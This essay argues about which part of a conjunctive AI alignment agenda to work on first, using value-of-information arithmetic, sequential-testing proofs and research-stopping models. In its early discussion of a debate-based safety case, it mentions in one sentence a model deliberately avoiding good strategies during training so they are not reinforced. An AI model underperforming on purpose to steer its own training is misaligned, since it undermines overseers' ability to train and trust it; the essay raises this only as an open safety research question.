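# Working first on the part of an alignment agenda most likely to be impossible

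## The choice of which part to work on first

AI alignment is the effort to steer advanced AI systems so that they reliably act as people intend, without harmful or unintended behaviour. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a UK government press release from February 2026, gives a definition close to this one. One common way to steer an AI system is to have people judge its outputs and reward the good ones. This method gets weaker as systems get better, because people cannot easily judge work that is beyond them. Researchers have many ideas for alternatives but no general solution. They often organise these ideas into agendas, which are research plans for aligning AI. Each agenda has several parts, and each part is a subproblem to solve.

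Some agendas are close to lists of independent questions. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compiled *Our priority research areas* for grant applicants. The list groups questions by discipline, ordered roughly from theory to experiment, and the institute suggests that readers click straight to their own field. If a question in one discipline turns out to have no answer, people in the others can carry on.

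Researchers at the same institute have also drawn up a plan with a very different structure. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines the argument that an AI company might one day give for trusting a system that does research inside the company. The system would learn honesty through debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judge decides who is right. The argument needs four claims: that training made the system play the debate game about as well as anyone can, that a system playing that well makes few mistakes, that its error rate stays low once it is in use, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. Because the argument needs all four, the plan is a conjunctive agenda, meaning one that succeeds only if every part succeeds.

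A conjunctive agenda succeeds only if all its parts do, so four independent parts with an 80% chance each give the whole a 41% chance. However good the work on three of them is, the agenda's chance of success cannot exceed that of the fourth. In the debate plan, the first claim looks like the weakest. It depends on evidence that the system did not avoid good strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced, and Buhl and colleagues write that they do not currently know how to get such evidence. They also point out that a company could use several independent arguments in parallel, so that a flaw in one need not be fatal. How conjunctive an agenda is therefore depends partly on its design.

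### The case for facing the doubtful part early

Suppose a team is deciding which part of an agenda to work on first. The agenda has three independent parts, all of which must succeed. Part A has a 90% chance of success, and it takes 12 months to find out whether it works. Part B has a 70% chance and takes 6 months, and Part C has a 20% chance and takes 18 months. The agenda therefore has a 12.6% chance of success (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.2).

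*Focus on the Hardest Part First*, a short web forum post by Johannes C. Mayer (2023), argues against starting with an easier part of an agenda, though most people would be tempted to. Mayer describes an agenda with three necessary parts, A, B and C. C is so hard that nobody is sure they can solve it, while A is much more manageable. If C cannot be solved, all the time that went into A will have been wasted. This is easy to miss while working on A, because the work may be fun and, if it gives quick feedback, the team constantly feels that it is making progress.

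That feeling can be misleading. If the team spends its first year on A and succeeds, the agenda's chance of success rises from 12.6% to 14%. If B works too six months later, the chance rises to 20%, so after a year and a half of unbroken success, the agenda will still probably fail. At the start, there is a 50% chance that the team will finish both A and B and then discover that C is impossible.

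The finished parts of a failed plan can sometimes be salvaged for another, but the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt reports in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* that in his own projects they mostly were not. He used to do the easy parts first. He might spend a while making sure that an algorithm had the statistical properties he wanted, then find that it was too inflexible for any realistic use. He could not simply swap in a different hard part, because the obstacle forced him to rethink the whole structure and discard the easy parts. After changing his approach, he went from little progress in over a year to finishing a project every four months on average. This is one person's account of his own productivity, and he says that other changes contributed. It is useful mainly for showing how doing the easy parts first can waste work.

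Mayer accepts working on A first if A will help to solve C or reveal something about whether C is tractable, but objects to working on A because C is frightening. The two cases can look the same from the outside, which is one reason the advice is harder to follow than it sounds.

In the comments on the original post, Mayer added that the argument applies only to problems whose solution requires every part. A commenter had offered the example of a company that runs a childcare marketplace, which can make some money by solving half of its problems and so has no reason to start with the worst of them. The same commenter suggested that the parts of alignment are working out what a model has learned about the world, measuring how far an input lies from the model's training data, and solving the principal-agent problem (how to get someone who acts on your behalf to serve your interests). Mayer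 replied that the last of these more or less is alignment, so the other two don't count as parts. In a proper list, removing any part must leave the problem unsolved.

People disagree about whether alignment itself is all-or-nothing. Mayer thinks that an AI system built on a 90% solution would be about 0% aligned and would kill us. The commenter thought this was an open question, and expected good work on A and B to have some value even if nobody ever solves C. Anyone who agrees with the commenter will consider fewer agendas conjunctive, and so will have more reason to start with the easier parts.

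The idea is older than its use in alignment. In *Tackle the Monkey First*, Teller (2016) asks how to divide time and money between training a monkey to recite Shakespeare and building the pedestal for it to stand on. Astro Teller, who runs X, a company that pursues long-shot technology projects, answers that none should go to the pedestal. People build it anyway because, when their boss asks for an update, a finished pedestal looks better than a list of reasons why the training is hard. His real example is Foghorn, an X project to turn seawater into carbon-neutral fuel. Making the fuel was relatively straightforward. The hard part was showing that it could compete on cost within five years. The team concluded that it should shut the project down, which freed the money for other projects.

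Teller and Mayer give different reasons for the same mistake. In Teller's story the pedestal impresses the boss, while in Mayer's the easy part reassures the researcher. *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay from December 2024, gives another explanation, that selection effects favour people who do easy things, whether or not those are the right things to do. If that is correct, a field could drift towards the easy parts even if none of its researchers were trying to impress a boss or reassure themselves. The easy things might sometimes be the right ones, as the essay acknowledges, but selection gives us no reason to think so. The fact that many researchers work on part A is therefore poor evidence that A is the place to start.

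### What early bad news is worth

Foghorn's team stopped wasting money on fuel and also freed that money for something else. We can judge how much that matters by using the value of information, which is how much better we expect our decisions to turn out if we learn something first. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (2021), written for people who model health policy, has separate measures for learning every unknown, learning one unknown perfectly, and collecting a particular set of data. The second measure applies to learning for certain whether C is possible.

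Suppose the three-part agenda is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Ignoring the cost of the work, its expected value is 12.6. Suppose also that the team must commit to either this agenda or a fallback agenda worth 10. With no further information, the team should choose the three-part agenda because it has the higher expected value.

Now suppose that the team can find out in advance whether C is possible. There is a 20% chance of good news. In that case only A and B remain in doubt, the agenda is worth 63 (0.9 × 0.7 × 100), and the team goes ahead. There is an 80% chance of bad news, and then the team takes the fallback and gets 10. The expected value is 0.2 × 63 + 0.8 × 10 = 20.6, a gain of 8 over the 12.6 it had before. The same sum for the other parts gives much smaller gains:

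| What the team learns in advance | Agenda's value after good news | Expected value with the news | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether A is possible | 14 | 13.6 | 1 |
| Whether B is possible | 18 | 15.6 | 3 |
| Whether C is possible | 63 | 20.6 | 8 |
| Whether all three are possible | 100 | 21.3 | 8.7 |

In each row, the gain is the chance of bad news multiplied by the value of the fallback. Knowing about C alone is worth nearly as much as knowing everything. This is the best argument for working first on the part most likely to be impossible. But the argument is incomplete because it ignores the time needed to get the news, and C takes three times as long to settle as B.

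If the team has no fallback, bad news about C leaves it with nothing. The expected value with the news is then 0.2 × 63 + 0.8 × 0 = 12.6, the same as without the news, so the gain is zero. *Value-of-Information*, a Stanford teaching slide deck, gives the general rule that information has no value if you will not change your decision. For the same reason, the third question in the practical checklist *What do you need to know to make a decision* is whether you would decide differently if you knew more.

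Starting with C can still save work, because a team that learns at the outset that C is impossible need not spend 18 months on A and B. But the saved time is useful only if the team has something else to do with it, which means having a fallback. Mayer and Teller both assume a fallback. Mayer says that if C proves impossible you should switch to a different way of reaching the goal, and Teller had other projects to spend Foghorn's money on.

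A graph of the best value the team can expect against its degree of belief that C is possible shows why the fallback makes such a difference. With no fallback, the graph is a straight line from 0 to 63, so the gains from good news and the losses from bad news cancel on average. With the fallback, the graph is flat at 10 until the belief reaches about 16% (10 divided by 63), then rises to 63. Bad news can now lower the expected value only to 10, while good news can still raise it to 63. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) proves the general result that a change to a decision problem makes information more valuable if and only if it makes this graph more convex, meaning that it bends upwards more.

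A better fallback makes news about C more valuable only until the fallback is worth as much as the agenda. They tie at a value of 12.6, where the gain from knowing about C peaks at about 10. Above that value, the team would choose the fallback without the news, and only good news could change its choice. The gain drops to 6.6 with a fallback worth 30 and to zero with one worth 63, because at 63 the team would stick to the fallback even if it knew that C was possible.

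The figure of 8 assumes that a team that chooses the three-part agenda can never return to the fallback, though it may be able to. If the fallback is still worth 10 after the agenda has failed, learning of the failure early only saves time. But the fallback may lose value in the meantime, because the people who could have pursued it may take other jobs, or the AI systems it was meant for may already be in use. If it would be worth only 4 by the time the team would otherwise learn that the agenda had failed, then finding out now is worth 0.8 × (10 − 4), or 4.8.

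All of this assumes that the team would act on bad news. A team that has promised its funders part C, and would continue regardless of what it learned, is in the same position as a team with no fallback. Teller thinks people will cheerfully set out to prove their own ideas wrong only after careful cultural engineering and long-term commitment from managers. If he is right, some of the value of early bad news depends on how an organisation treats the people who bring it.

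### Three meanings of "hardest"

Mayer's title tells researchers to begin with the hardest part, but "hardest" can mean slowest, least understood, or most likely to be impossible. The arithmetic above supports the advice only in the last sense.

Steinhardt uses a pair of tasks to separate likely failure from slowness. One is a long and tricky calculation of a kind he has done many times, which will take 12 hours and has a 90% chance of working out. The other is new to him, will take 2 hours, and has a 65% chance. The calculation is harder in the sense that it takes more effort, but the new task should come first because it is more likely to sink the project and will do so sooner. In the three-part example, A likewise takes twice as long as B, but B is three times as likely to fail. Part C is the most likely to fail, which is a reason to do it early, but it is also the slowest, which is a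 reason to wait. A sensible rule has to weigh both factors, and can do so by dividing a part's chance of failing by the time or money needed to find out whether it fails.

Poor understanding is different again. *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* defines the "Hard Parts" of alignment as the constraints that researchers run into over and over and have no idea how to solve. This definition describes what researchers don't know, so a Hard Part may still have a short, simple solution that nobody has thought of. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026), an economist's model of research, makes a related distinction between exercises, where the method is clear, and problems, where the solver does not know at first how to proceed. When an attempt at a problem fails, the approach may have been bad, or it may have been good but needed more time because the problem is hard.

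This affects how to read the 20% estimate for part C. The estimate might come from people who understand C well and have seen most things like it fail, in which case another month of thought will probably leave it near 20%. It might instead be a guess with little behind it. Then the same month could move it to 2% or 60%, and the team should switch to its fallback as soon as the estimate drops below 16%.

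## The order that wastes least work when each part passes or fails outright

When every part of an agenda must succeed, a team that starts with the part that has the highest chance of failing per unit of time or money, and continues in descending order, will on average do the least work before it finishes or finds a part that is impossible. This holds exactly if the team works on one part at a time, learns whether a part is possible only after putting in the full time, and stops at the first failure.

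The proof for two parts takes a few lines. Part 1 costs c₁ and succeeds with probability p₁, and part 2 costs c₂ and succeeds with probability p₂. A team that starts with part 1 always pays c₁ but pays c₂ only if part 1 succeeds, so its expected cost is c₁ + p₁c₂. If it starts with part 2, its expected cost is c₂ + p₂c₁. Part 1 should go first when

c₁ + p₁c₂ < c₂ + p₂c₁

Gathering the terms in c₁ on the left and those in c₂ on the right gives

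c₁(1 − p₂) < c₂(1 − p₁)

and dividing both sides by c₁c₂ gives the rule:

(1 − p₁)/c₁ > (1 − p₂)/c₂

In the middle line, c₂(1 − p₁) is the work the team can expect to save by starting with part 1, because part 1 fails with probability 1 − p₁ and the team then never has to start part 2. The first of two methods in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* compares tasks this way. In Steinhardt's example, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard one takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance. Doing the easy task first saves 24 minutes on average (10% of 240), while doing the hard task first saves 18 (60% of 30). So the easy task should go first, even though the hard one is six times as likely to fail. Steinhardt had given up his habit of starting with the easy parts, but it is the better choice in this example. The order would reverse if the hard task took 2 hours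 or the easy one had a 95% chance of success.

Starting with the riskiest part is the best order when all the parts take equally long, because they then differ only in their chance of failure. When all the parts are equally likely to succeed, the quickest should go first. Steinhardt points out that working from easiest to hardest is correct in that case, but thinks the steps of a project rarely all have the same chance of success.

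### Any number of parts

Comparing two neighbouring tasks at a time is enough to find the order that wastes least work. Steinhardt mistakenly believed that his first method becomes unworkable with more than two tasks because one would have to compare every possible order, and ten tasks have 3,628,800 orders.

In any ordering, swapping two adjacent parts, i and then j, changes only the expected work on that pair. The team reaches the earlier parts before either i or j, and it reaches the later parts only if both i and j succeed, which is equally likely in either order. If P is the chance that everything before the pair succeeds, the pair adds P(cᵢ + pᵢcⱼ) to the expected work before the swap and P(cⱼ + pⱼcᵢ) after it. This is the two-part comparison multiplied by P, so the swap saves work whenever j has the higher failure probability per unit of work.

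Swapping two neighbouring parts that are in the wrong order never raises the expected work, and repeating such swaps eventually ranks the parts from highest to lowest. This is true from any starting order, including the best one, so no order can beat the ranked one. Ranking ten parts takes only ten divisions and a sort.

The team also cannot do better by choosing each part as it goes along. It continues only if every part so far has succeeded, so only one set of past results is possible at each choice, and the team can plan for it from the start.

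The rule comes from the inspection of machines and manufactured goods. RAND's 1956 report *Optimal Sequential Testing* discusses the order in which to test and repair the components of a complicated machine that has broken down. *Sequential testing of n-out-of-n systems* (Rostami, Creemers and colleagues, 2018) studies machines that work only if every component works, and justifies the ranking with the same swap. Steinhardt's worry also has a precedent. According to *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model* (Grieshop, 1972), Price posed the problem for factory inspection in 1959 and said that one had to evaluate every sequence, but Mitten then proved that ranking by a simple ratio was enough, in work published in 1960. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) credits the rule to a 1972 paper by Butterworth, so several people seem to have found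 it.

The best order is the same for a research team that wants the payoff from a finished agenda as for an inspector who wants to know whether a machine works. *Project scheduling with modular project completion on a bottleneck resource*, by Coolen, Wei and colleagues, gives a formula that shows why. A project's expected profit is the payoff multiplied by the success chances of all the parts it needs, minus the expected costs. The product of the chances is the same in every order, so the order affects only the expected costs. This assumes that the team values a payoff equally whenever it arrives.

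### The rule applied to the three-part agenda

In the three-part example, the failure probability per month of work is 0.0083 for A (0.1/12), 0.05 for B (0.3/6) and 0.044 for C (0.8/18). The best order is therefore B, C, A.

| Order | Calculation | Expected months of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B-C-A | 6 + 0.7 × 18 + 0.14 × 12 | 20.3 |
| C-B-A (riskiest-first) | 18 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.14 × 12 | 20.9 |
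| C-A-B | 18 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.18 × 6 | 21.5 |
| B-A-C | 6 + 0.7 × 12 + 0.63 × 18 | 25.7 |
| A-B-C (easiest-first) | 12 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.63 × 18 | 28.7 |
| A-C-B | 12 + 0.9 × 18 + 0.18 × 6 | 29.3 |

Riskiest-first takes less than three weeks longer than the best order, while easiest-first takes over eight months longer. All three orders that put C before A take less than 22 months, and the other three take more than 25. So Mayer's advice is right about whether to do A or C first, which is the choice that matters most, and slightly wrong about where to put B.

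The order can also determine whether the agenda is worth starting. Suppose success would be worth 200 months of the team's work. With a 12.6% chance of success, the agenda's expected value is about 25 months in every order. The expected work is less than that for B-C-A but more for A-B-C, so a team that insisted on starting with A should turn the agenda down.

A further part, D, has a 95% chance of success and takes a week. Its failure probability per month of work is about 0.22 (0.05 divided by 0.23 months), more than four times B's, so it goes before all the others. That week of work gives the team a one-in-20 chance of avoiding the remaining 20 months. Doing D first brings the expected total to 19.5 months, compared with 20.3 if D comes last. A team that strictly did the riskiest part first would leave D until last, because it is the safest. Any week-long part should come before B if its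 chance of failing is more than about 1.2%.

This qualifies Teller's advice to do no work on the pedestal until the monkey can recite. If the pedestal is certain to work, it belongs at the end. But if there were a one-in-20 chance that nobody could build it, and a week's work would settle the question, it should come before the monkey, even if five months of training the monkey were certain to fail.

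### When failure can show up partway through

So far the team has learned nothing about a part until the end. Steinhardt's second method drops this assumption and supposes instead that a failure is equally likely to appear in each minute of work, however long the work has already gone on. A 30-minute task with a 15% chance of failing, for example, has a chance of roughly 0.5% of failing in each minute. In general, if failures appear at a rate λ, the chance of getting through a task of length T without one is e^(−λT). This has to equal the task's success probability p, which gives

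λ = ln(1/p)/T

The task with the highest rate goes first. For Steinhardt's pair, the rate is 0.0035 per minute for the easy task and 0.0038 for the hard one, so the hard task now goes first.

The better order reverses because, if the four-hour task is going to fail, the team will usually hit the failure before the four hours are up. This cuts the expected time on the hard task from 240 minutes to 157, but on the easy task only from 30 to 28. The reversal makes little difference, since the expected total is 168.5 minutes with the hard task first and 169.9 with the easy task first.

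The second method is the same rule as the first, with expected time in place of full time. At a constant failure rate λ, the team spends an average of (1 − p)/λ on a task. Dividing the chance of failing, 1 − p, by that expected time gives λ. The swapping proof therefore still works, and the team doesn't have to choose between a method that is accurate for two tasks and one that can handle ten.

The same idea applies to parts a team can attempt more than once. Grieshop describes a proposal by Miller for US Army basic combat training that would let recruits repeat a course and its test up to a fixed number of times before dropping out. Miller proved that ranking the courses by the chance of failing for good, divided by the expected cost of all the attempts, gives the sequence with the lowest expected cost. A research team that plans to try three approaches to a part before giving up on it is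 in much the same position, provided it can estimate the chance that all three will fail.

The change of assumption matters more for the three-part agenda than for Steinhardt's pair. The failure rates are now 0.089 per month for C, 0.059 for B and 0.009 for A, so the best order is now riskiest first. Expected work is 11.6 months for C-B-A, 12.9 for B-C-A and 21.6 for A-B-C. Doubtful parts move up because the ranking now uses ln(1/p) instead of 1 − p. The two are nearly equal when a part is likely to succeed, but at a 20% chance of success ln(1/p) is 1.61 and 1 − p is 0.8.

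Steinhardt thinks both assumptions are probably somewhat wrong. Which is closer to the truth depends on the part. A counterexample can rule out a planned proof on the first day, whereas an experiment that needs a finished system may produce no useful results until the system is built. Both assumptions also depend on the team recognising a failure when it happens, but sometimes the only sign of failure is that nothing has worked yet.

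Steinhardt expects ranking tasks by failure rate to make a researcher two to three times as efficient, but his figure is a guess from experience and he gives no data for it. The gain in the three-part example is smaller. Easiest-first takes 1.4 times as much work as the best order if failures appear only at the end, and 1.9 times if they can appear midway. Agendas with a bigger contrast between their parts would gain more.

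### Where the rule stops applying

The rule minimises expected work and does nothing for the chance of success. The three-part agenda has a 12.6% chance in every order.

A deadline can change the best order. Suppose again that the agenda is worth 100 if it succeeds and the team has a fallback worth 10, but that the fallback is available only until month 18 and failures show up only at the end of a part. A team that starts with C has an 80% chance of learning that the agenda has failed in time to switch. A team that starts with B has only a 30% chance, because if B succeeds, the team will be 12 months into C and still won't know whether it works when the fallback expires. Leaving aside the work required, starting with C has an expected value of 20.6, compared with 15.6 for starting with B. The team should therefore start with C, even though that means slightly more expected work.

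A deadline also makes the problem harder to solve. Ünlüyurt reports that a version in which testing must stop after a set number of tests is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

A team in a hurry might also work on several parts at once. Coolen and colleagues rule this out by assuming a single scarce resource, such as a specialist or a piece of equipment, that can handle only one activity at a time. Suppose instead that a second team of the same size could work on C while the first settled B. Both would stop if B failed, and one team would do A afterwards if B and C both succeeded. The expected time until the agenda succeeds or fails would fall from 20.3 months to 16.1, and the expected work would rise from 20.3 team-months to 22.1. Saving about four months would often justify the extra work.

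Sometimes one part cannot begin until another is finished. In an example from Rostami and colleagues, the test most likely to fail costs 1 and has a 10% chance of passing, but it has to wait for a test that costs 5 and has a 90% chance. The best sequence runs the safer test first and the doubtful one straight after it. Treated as a single part, the two cost 5.9 on average (5 + 0.9 × 1) and have a 91% chance of failing, which gives them a higher failure probability per unit cost than either of the other tests in the example. It can therefore make sense to start with an easy part when a doubtful one depends on it.

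With many such constraints, the general problem is NP-hard. De Reyck and Leus (2008) show in *R&D project scheduling when activities may fail* that it is also NP-hard for research projects in which any failure ends the project and later payoffs count for less. This shouldn't be a problem for anyone planning an alignment agenda, since an agenda with five parts has only 120 possible orders, which a spreadsheet can list. For larger problems with 120 tests each, Rostami and colleagues' algorithm found the best sequence in all but one of 90.

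Dependence between parts is a more serious difficulty. Suppose the three-part agenda had a fourth part, E, with the same length and the same chance of success as B. The rule would put E next to B, ahead of C. But if B and E rest on the same assumption, so that they succeed or fail together, then once B has worked, E's outcome is already known and E should go last. A team can allow for this by working out the chance of each possible combination of successes and failures. Ünlüyurt notes that finding the best order is NP-complete when the outcomes can depend on one another in any way, although one method is guaranteed to take no more than four times the minimum work. For a short agenda, determining how the parts depend on one another is harder than finding the best order.

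The rule also needs numbers that people usually have to guess. Ünlüyurt notes that the costs and probabilities in these problems are typically estimates, and that papers applying the methods to real data are quite rare. Steinhardt calls the figures in his examples completely made up. In his own work he sorts chances of success into rough buckets, and after practice his estimates of how long a task will take are off by about 30% on average.

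An error of that size is enough to change the order of B and C. C would move ahead of B if it took less than 16 months instead of 18, or if its chance of success were below 10% instead of 20%. But B and C are close in the ranking, so putting them in the wrong order would waste little work. A's position is much more secure. If failures appear only at the end of a part, A's chance of success would have to drop from 90% to below 47% before A should go ahead of C. Rough guesses are therefore good enough to show that the team shouldn't spend its first year on A.

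## When the only sign of impossibility is that nothing has worked yet

The ordering rule assumes that a team eventually finds out whether each part is possible. Occasionally a proof or counterexample settles the question. More often, researchers spend a year or two on a part, nothing they try works, and they have to decide whether to continue when the part might be impossible or might just need more time.

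*When to Abandon a Research Project and Search for a New One* (McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2018) studies this decision. In the simplest version of its model, a part is possible with probability p. If it is possible, success arrives at a constant rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ. The team gets no sign of how close it is until it succeeds.

After a time t without success, the part may be impossible, which had probability 1 − p from the start, or it may be possible but still unsolved, which has probability p·e^(−λt). The current chance q that the part is possible is therefore

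q = p·e^(−λt) / (p·e^(−λt) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 0.5 and λ is 0.5 a year, so a part that is possible takes two years on average. Two years without success then lower q from 50% to 27%. If λ is 0.1 a year, the same two years lower it only to 45%. A team that starts with a slow part therefore learns little from two years without success, because it would probably have had none even if the part were possible.

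Steinhardt's second method also uses a constant rate, but the rate is of failures, so a month in which nothing happens is good news there and bad news here, where the team is waiting for something to work. A team needs to know whether it is watching for failures or successes before it can learn anything from a quiet month.

Giving up on the slow part after two years would be a mistake 45% of the time. Error rates that high do seem to occur in practice. In *Learning When to Quit*, Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino (2018) studied proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. They estimate that 60% of the proposals were publishable, but that only a third of the publishable ones got through review. If no bad proposals got through, then 80 of every 100 proposals failed, and half of those 80 were good. Authors learned faster whether their idea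 was good if they were experienced or if their proposal got more attention from the community.

### When to quit

Suppose that success is worth R and that the work costs c a year. In a short period dt, the team pays c·dt and has a chance of λq·dt of winning R. Working a little longer is worthwhile if λqR is greater than c. Since q keeps falling while nothing works, once the next month isn't worth its cost, no later month will be either. Ignoring discounting, the team should therefore quit when

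λqR = c

Suppose the reward R for solving the part is 20, the work costs 1 a year, and the initial probability p that the part is possible is 0.5. Suppose also that, if the part is possible, the team solves it at a rate λ of 0.5 a year. The team should quit when q, the current probability that the part is possible, falls to 10%, which takes 4.4 years without success. If the part is possible, there is an 11% chance that the team will quit before solving it. If λ is 0.1 instead, the expected reward per year, λqR, equals the cost at the start and then falls below it, so the part is not worth starting.

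The running cost should include what the team gives up by not working on something else. McCardle and colleagues assume that the only alternative is to search for a new project. Their plain-language summary, *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project* (INSEAD Knowledge), reports that under this assumption the best time to quit hardly depends on the chance of success, provided that chance is below about 50%. It depends mainly on how quickly the team finds new projects and how quickly it usually finishes the ones that work.

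This is surprising, since p clearly matters in the rule above. A simple calculation shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that a team wants its first success as soon as possible, that it takes 1/μ years on average to find a new project, and that every project has the same p and λ. The best time limit T for each project satisfies

e^(λT) = 1 + λT + λ/(μ(1 − p))

The chance of success, p, appears only in 1 − p, which changes little while p is small. A low p makes the current project less promising, but it makes every possible replacement less promising too. The table compares the two situations, with λ at 0.5 a year and a search that takes six months on average.

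| Chance that the part is possible | Time limit with a fixed reward of 20 and cost of 1 | Time limit if the alternative is an equally doubtful project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Not worth starting | 1.3 years |
| 30% | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 50% | 4.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 7.2 years | 2.5 years |

If the team could find new projects in three months instead of six, the limit for a 30% chance would fall from 1.5 years to 1.1. So a team that would replace its agenda with a similar one can set a sensible limit without a good estimate of p, though it would need that estimate if it had one particular fallback in mind.

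### How the other parts affect the time to quit

In a conjunctive agenda, solving C is valuable because it gives a chance to finish the agenda, so solving it is worth more when the other parts are already done.

Suppose again that the three-part agenda would be worth 200 months of the team's work, and that C has a 20% chance of being possible. This time, C takes 18 months on average to solve if it is possible, and no result will show that it is impossible. A and B still pass or fail on schedule. For a team that starts with C, solving it is worth about 112 months (63% of 200, minus the 14 months of work the team should expect on B and A), so the team should quit after about five months without a solution. If A and B had already succeeded, solving C would be worth 200 months, and the team should keep going for nearly 17.

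In the second case, the finished parts make success at C more valuable, so persisting for longer is not the sunk-cost fallacy, which is continuing with something because of what one has already put into it.

The order of work now affects the agenda's chance of success, unlike when every part gave a definite answer. The chance is 2.9% if the team starts with C and 7.6% if it leaves C until last. Even so, only orders with C first are worth starting, and the best of them is worth only about half a month of work. The best order with C last loses about nine months on average, because the team usually wastes a lot of work on A and B.

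Riskiest-first is still the right choice here, but it means giving up on C quickly. If C is possible, the team has only a 23% chance of solving it in the time allowed. If success were worth 2,000 months instead of 200, a team starting with C should persist for more than four years. People who think solving alignment would be enormously valuable should be slow to treat a few months without success as a reason to stop.

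### A bad approach or a hard problem

The calculations so far treat work on a part as a single effort, but a team can try several approaches. In Wu's model of research, the solver can spend resources to think up new approaches. Each approach is either flawed and never works, or sound and eventually works. Sound approaches take longer on average if the problem is hard, and the solver doesn't know whether the problem is hard.

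If the solver knew how hard the problem was, the best policy would be to give each approach the same amount of work before dropping it for good. Wu proves that when the difficulty is unknown, the best policy alternates between trying a new approach and returning to old ones. In one example, three-quarters of approaches are sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A sound approach takes half a unit of time on average if the problem is easy and one unit if it is hard. The solver works on the first approach until time 1.06 and on a second until 2.12, then divides the work between both until 2.25 before starting on a third.

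The solver goes back to the first approach because failing with the second makes it more likely that the problem is hard, which would explain why the first had not worked either. With the numbers in Wu's example, the chance that the first approach is sound rises from 41% to 43% while the solver is failing with the second. That doesn't mean the first approach will now work sooner, since even a sound approach is slow on a hard problem. But a new approach also looks less attractive than it did, and thinking of one takes effort.

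The same model can show how to learn quickly whether a part is possible. If the numbers from the example stay the same but the hard version of the problem is impossible, a solver who spends four units of time on one approach will fail. That solver should still give the problem a 20% chance of being solvable, because the approach may have been flawed. A solver who spends one unit on each of four approaches should lower that chance to 1.5%. So a team that wants to find out early whether a doubtful part is possible should divide its time among several approaches. This depends on Wu's assumption that the soundness of one approach is independent of the others. Failures of four versions of the same idea would be much weaker evidence of impossibility.

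Wu also finds that a solver should never stop producing new approaches if even a hard problem can be solved eventually. After enough fruitless work, the solver concludes that all the existing approaches are flawed. Flawed approaches provide no evidence about how hard the problem is, so the solver's estimate of its difficulty returns to where it began, and a new approach is worth producing again. If a hard problem is impossible, there is a maximum number of approaches worth trying. The first result doesn't justify persisting indefinitely in practice, because Wu's solver uses resources only to produce new ideas, not to work on them, and has nothing better to do, whereas a team with a fallback should stop sooner.

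People who work for someone else may also explore too little. In Wu's model of an investor and an entrepreneur, the entrepreneur does all the work of thinking up approaches but gets only part of the reward, so they try too few approaches and spend too long on each.

### Paying for one stage at a time

A funder who doesn't know whether a part is possible can pay for a little work and then decide again. If success is worth 200 months of work, the original three-part agenda is worth funding only because the funder can stop at the first failure. A funder who had to commit to all 36 months in advance should refuse.

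Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, give a rule for projects of this kind. Every stage is necessary, the benefit comes only at the end, and the funder can stop at any time. They assume that news arrives gradually, and that the remaining uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. Let μ be the current estimate of the finished project's benefit, σ the standard deviation of that benefit, and C the expected cost of completing the project. The funder should continue if and only if

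C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y is a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of Y over all values of at least μ. It increases with σ, so a funder should be more willing to continue when there is more left to learn. If σ is more than about 1.25 times C, continuing can be worthwhile even when μ is slightly negative. The funder expects the finished project to be worse than nothing, but will finish it only if the estimate improves.

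Weitzman, Newey and Rabin used this rule in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels* to decide whether the US government should subsidise developing liquid fuel from coal. In 1980 they expected the fuel to cost $44 a barrel, when oil cost $30. A $10 billion programme would pay for three to five full-sized plants and resolve most of the uncertainty about the cost. They calculated that the programme was worth starting if the expected gap between the two prices ten years later was no more than $11. The gap was then $14, but plausible increases in the price of oil would narrow it enough, so they recommended going ahead. Their case rested on the small chance that the fuel would turn out much cheaper than expected.

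As the programme spends its money, there is less left to learn, and the largest acceptable gap falls steadily to zero. Halfway through, it would be $5.50. A project that seems unlikely to succeed at the start therefore has to look more promising as it proceeds, so Weitzman and colleagues advised the government to drop the programme if its expectations merely stayed the same for some time.

Roberts and Weitzman leave aside research in which nothing changes until a sudden breakthrough, so their formula doesn't apply directly to a part that fails silently. The lesson about standing still applies to both kinds of research. They also assume the order of the stages is fixed, but say that a funder who can choose should begin with the stages that give the most information per unit of expected cost. This extends the ordering rule to stages that turn out better or worse than expected instead of passing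 or failing.

### Fixing the stopping point in advance

If a team will see no results until it succeeds, it can work out before it starts when to quit. The 4.4 years in the earlier example depend only on p, λ, the reward and the cost, which the team has to estimate at the outset anyway.

Kathy Hannun led Foghorn, the seawater-fuel project at X. In *Three things I learned from turning seawater into fuel* (2016), she writes that a team can more easily choose good criteria for stopping a project if it does so at the beginning, when it is relatively clear-headed and has not yet invested much money or emotion. X calls these criteria "kill metrics".

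Foghorn's criterion was to produce the equivalent of a gallon of gasoline for $5 within five years. Another $3 for distribution, marketing, profit and so on would bring the price to $8, which was competitive in the most expensive markets, such as Scandinavia, when the project began. Half of the team's work was estimating costs, with help from a chemical engineer who had modelled them for oil refineries. According to Greentech Media's *How Google Is Using Moonshots to Solve Climate Change*, the team originally expected to make the fuel for $5 to $6 a gallon. After two years the estimate was closer to $15, and the price of gasoline had dropped to about $3.

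Even with numbers like these, Hannun found it hard to decide that the flaw was fatal, because a breakthrough might always be close. She says the decision to end a project is almost always based on "probability, not certainty". Nobody had shown that cheap fuel from seawater was impossible, and she still thought the underlying technologies could improve significantly. Hohne (2021) reports in *Quitting = optimism?* that the team published its research for others to use. The criterion tested whether X should keep paying, which is easier to answer than whether cheap fuel from seawater was possible.

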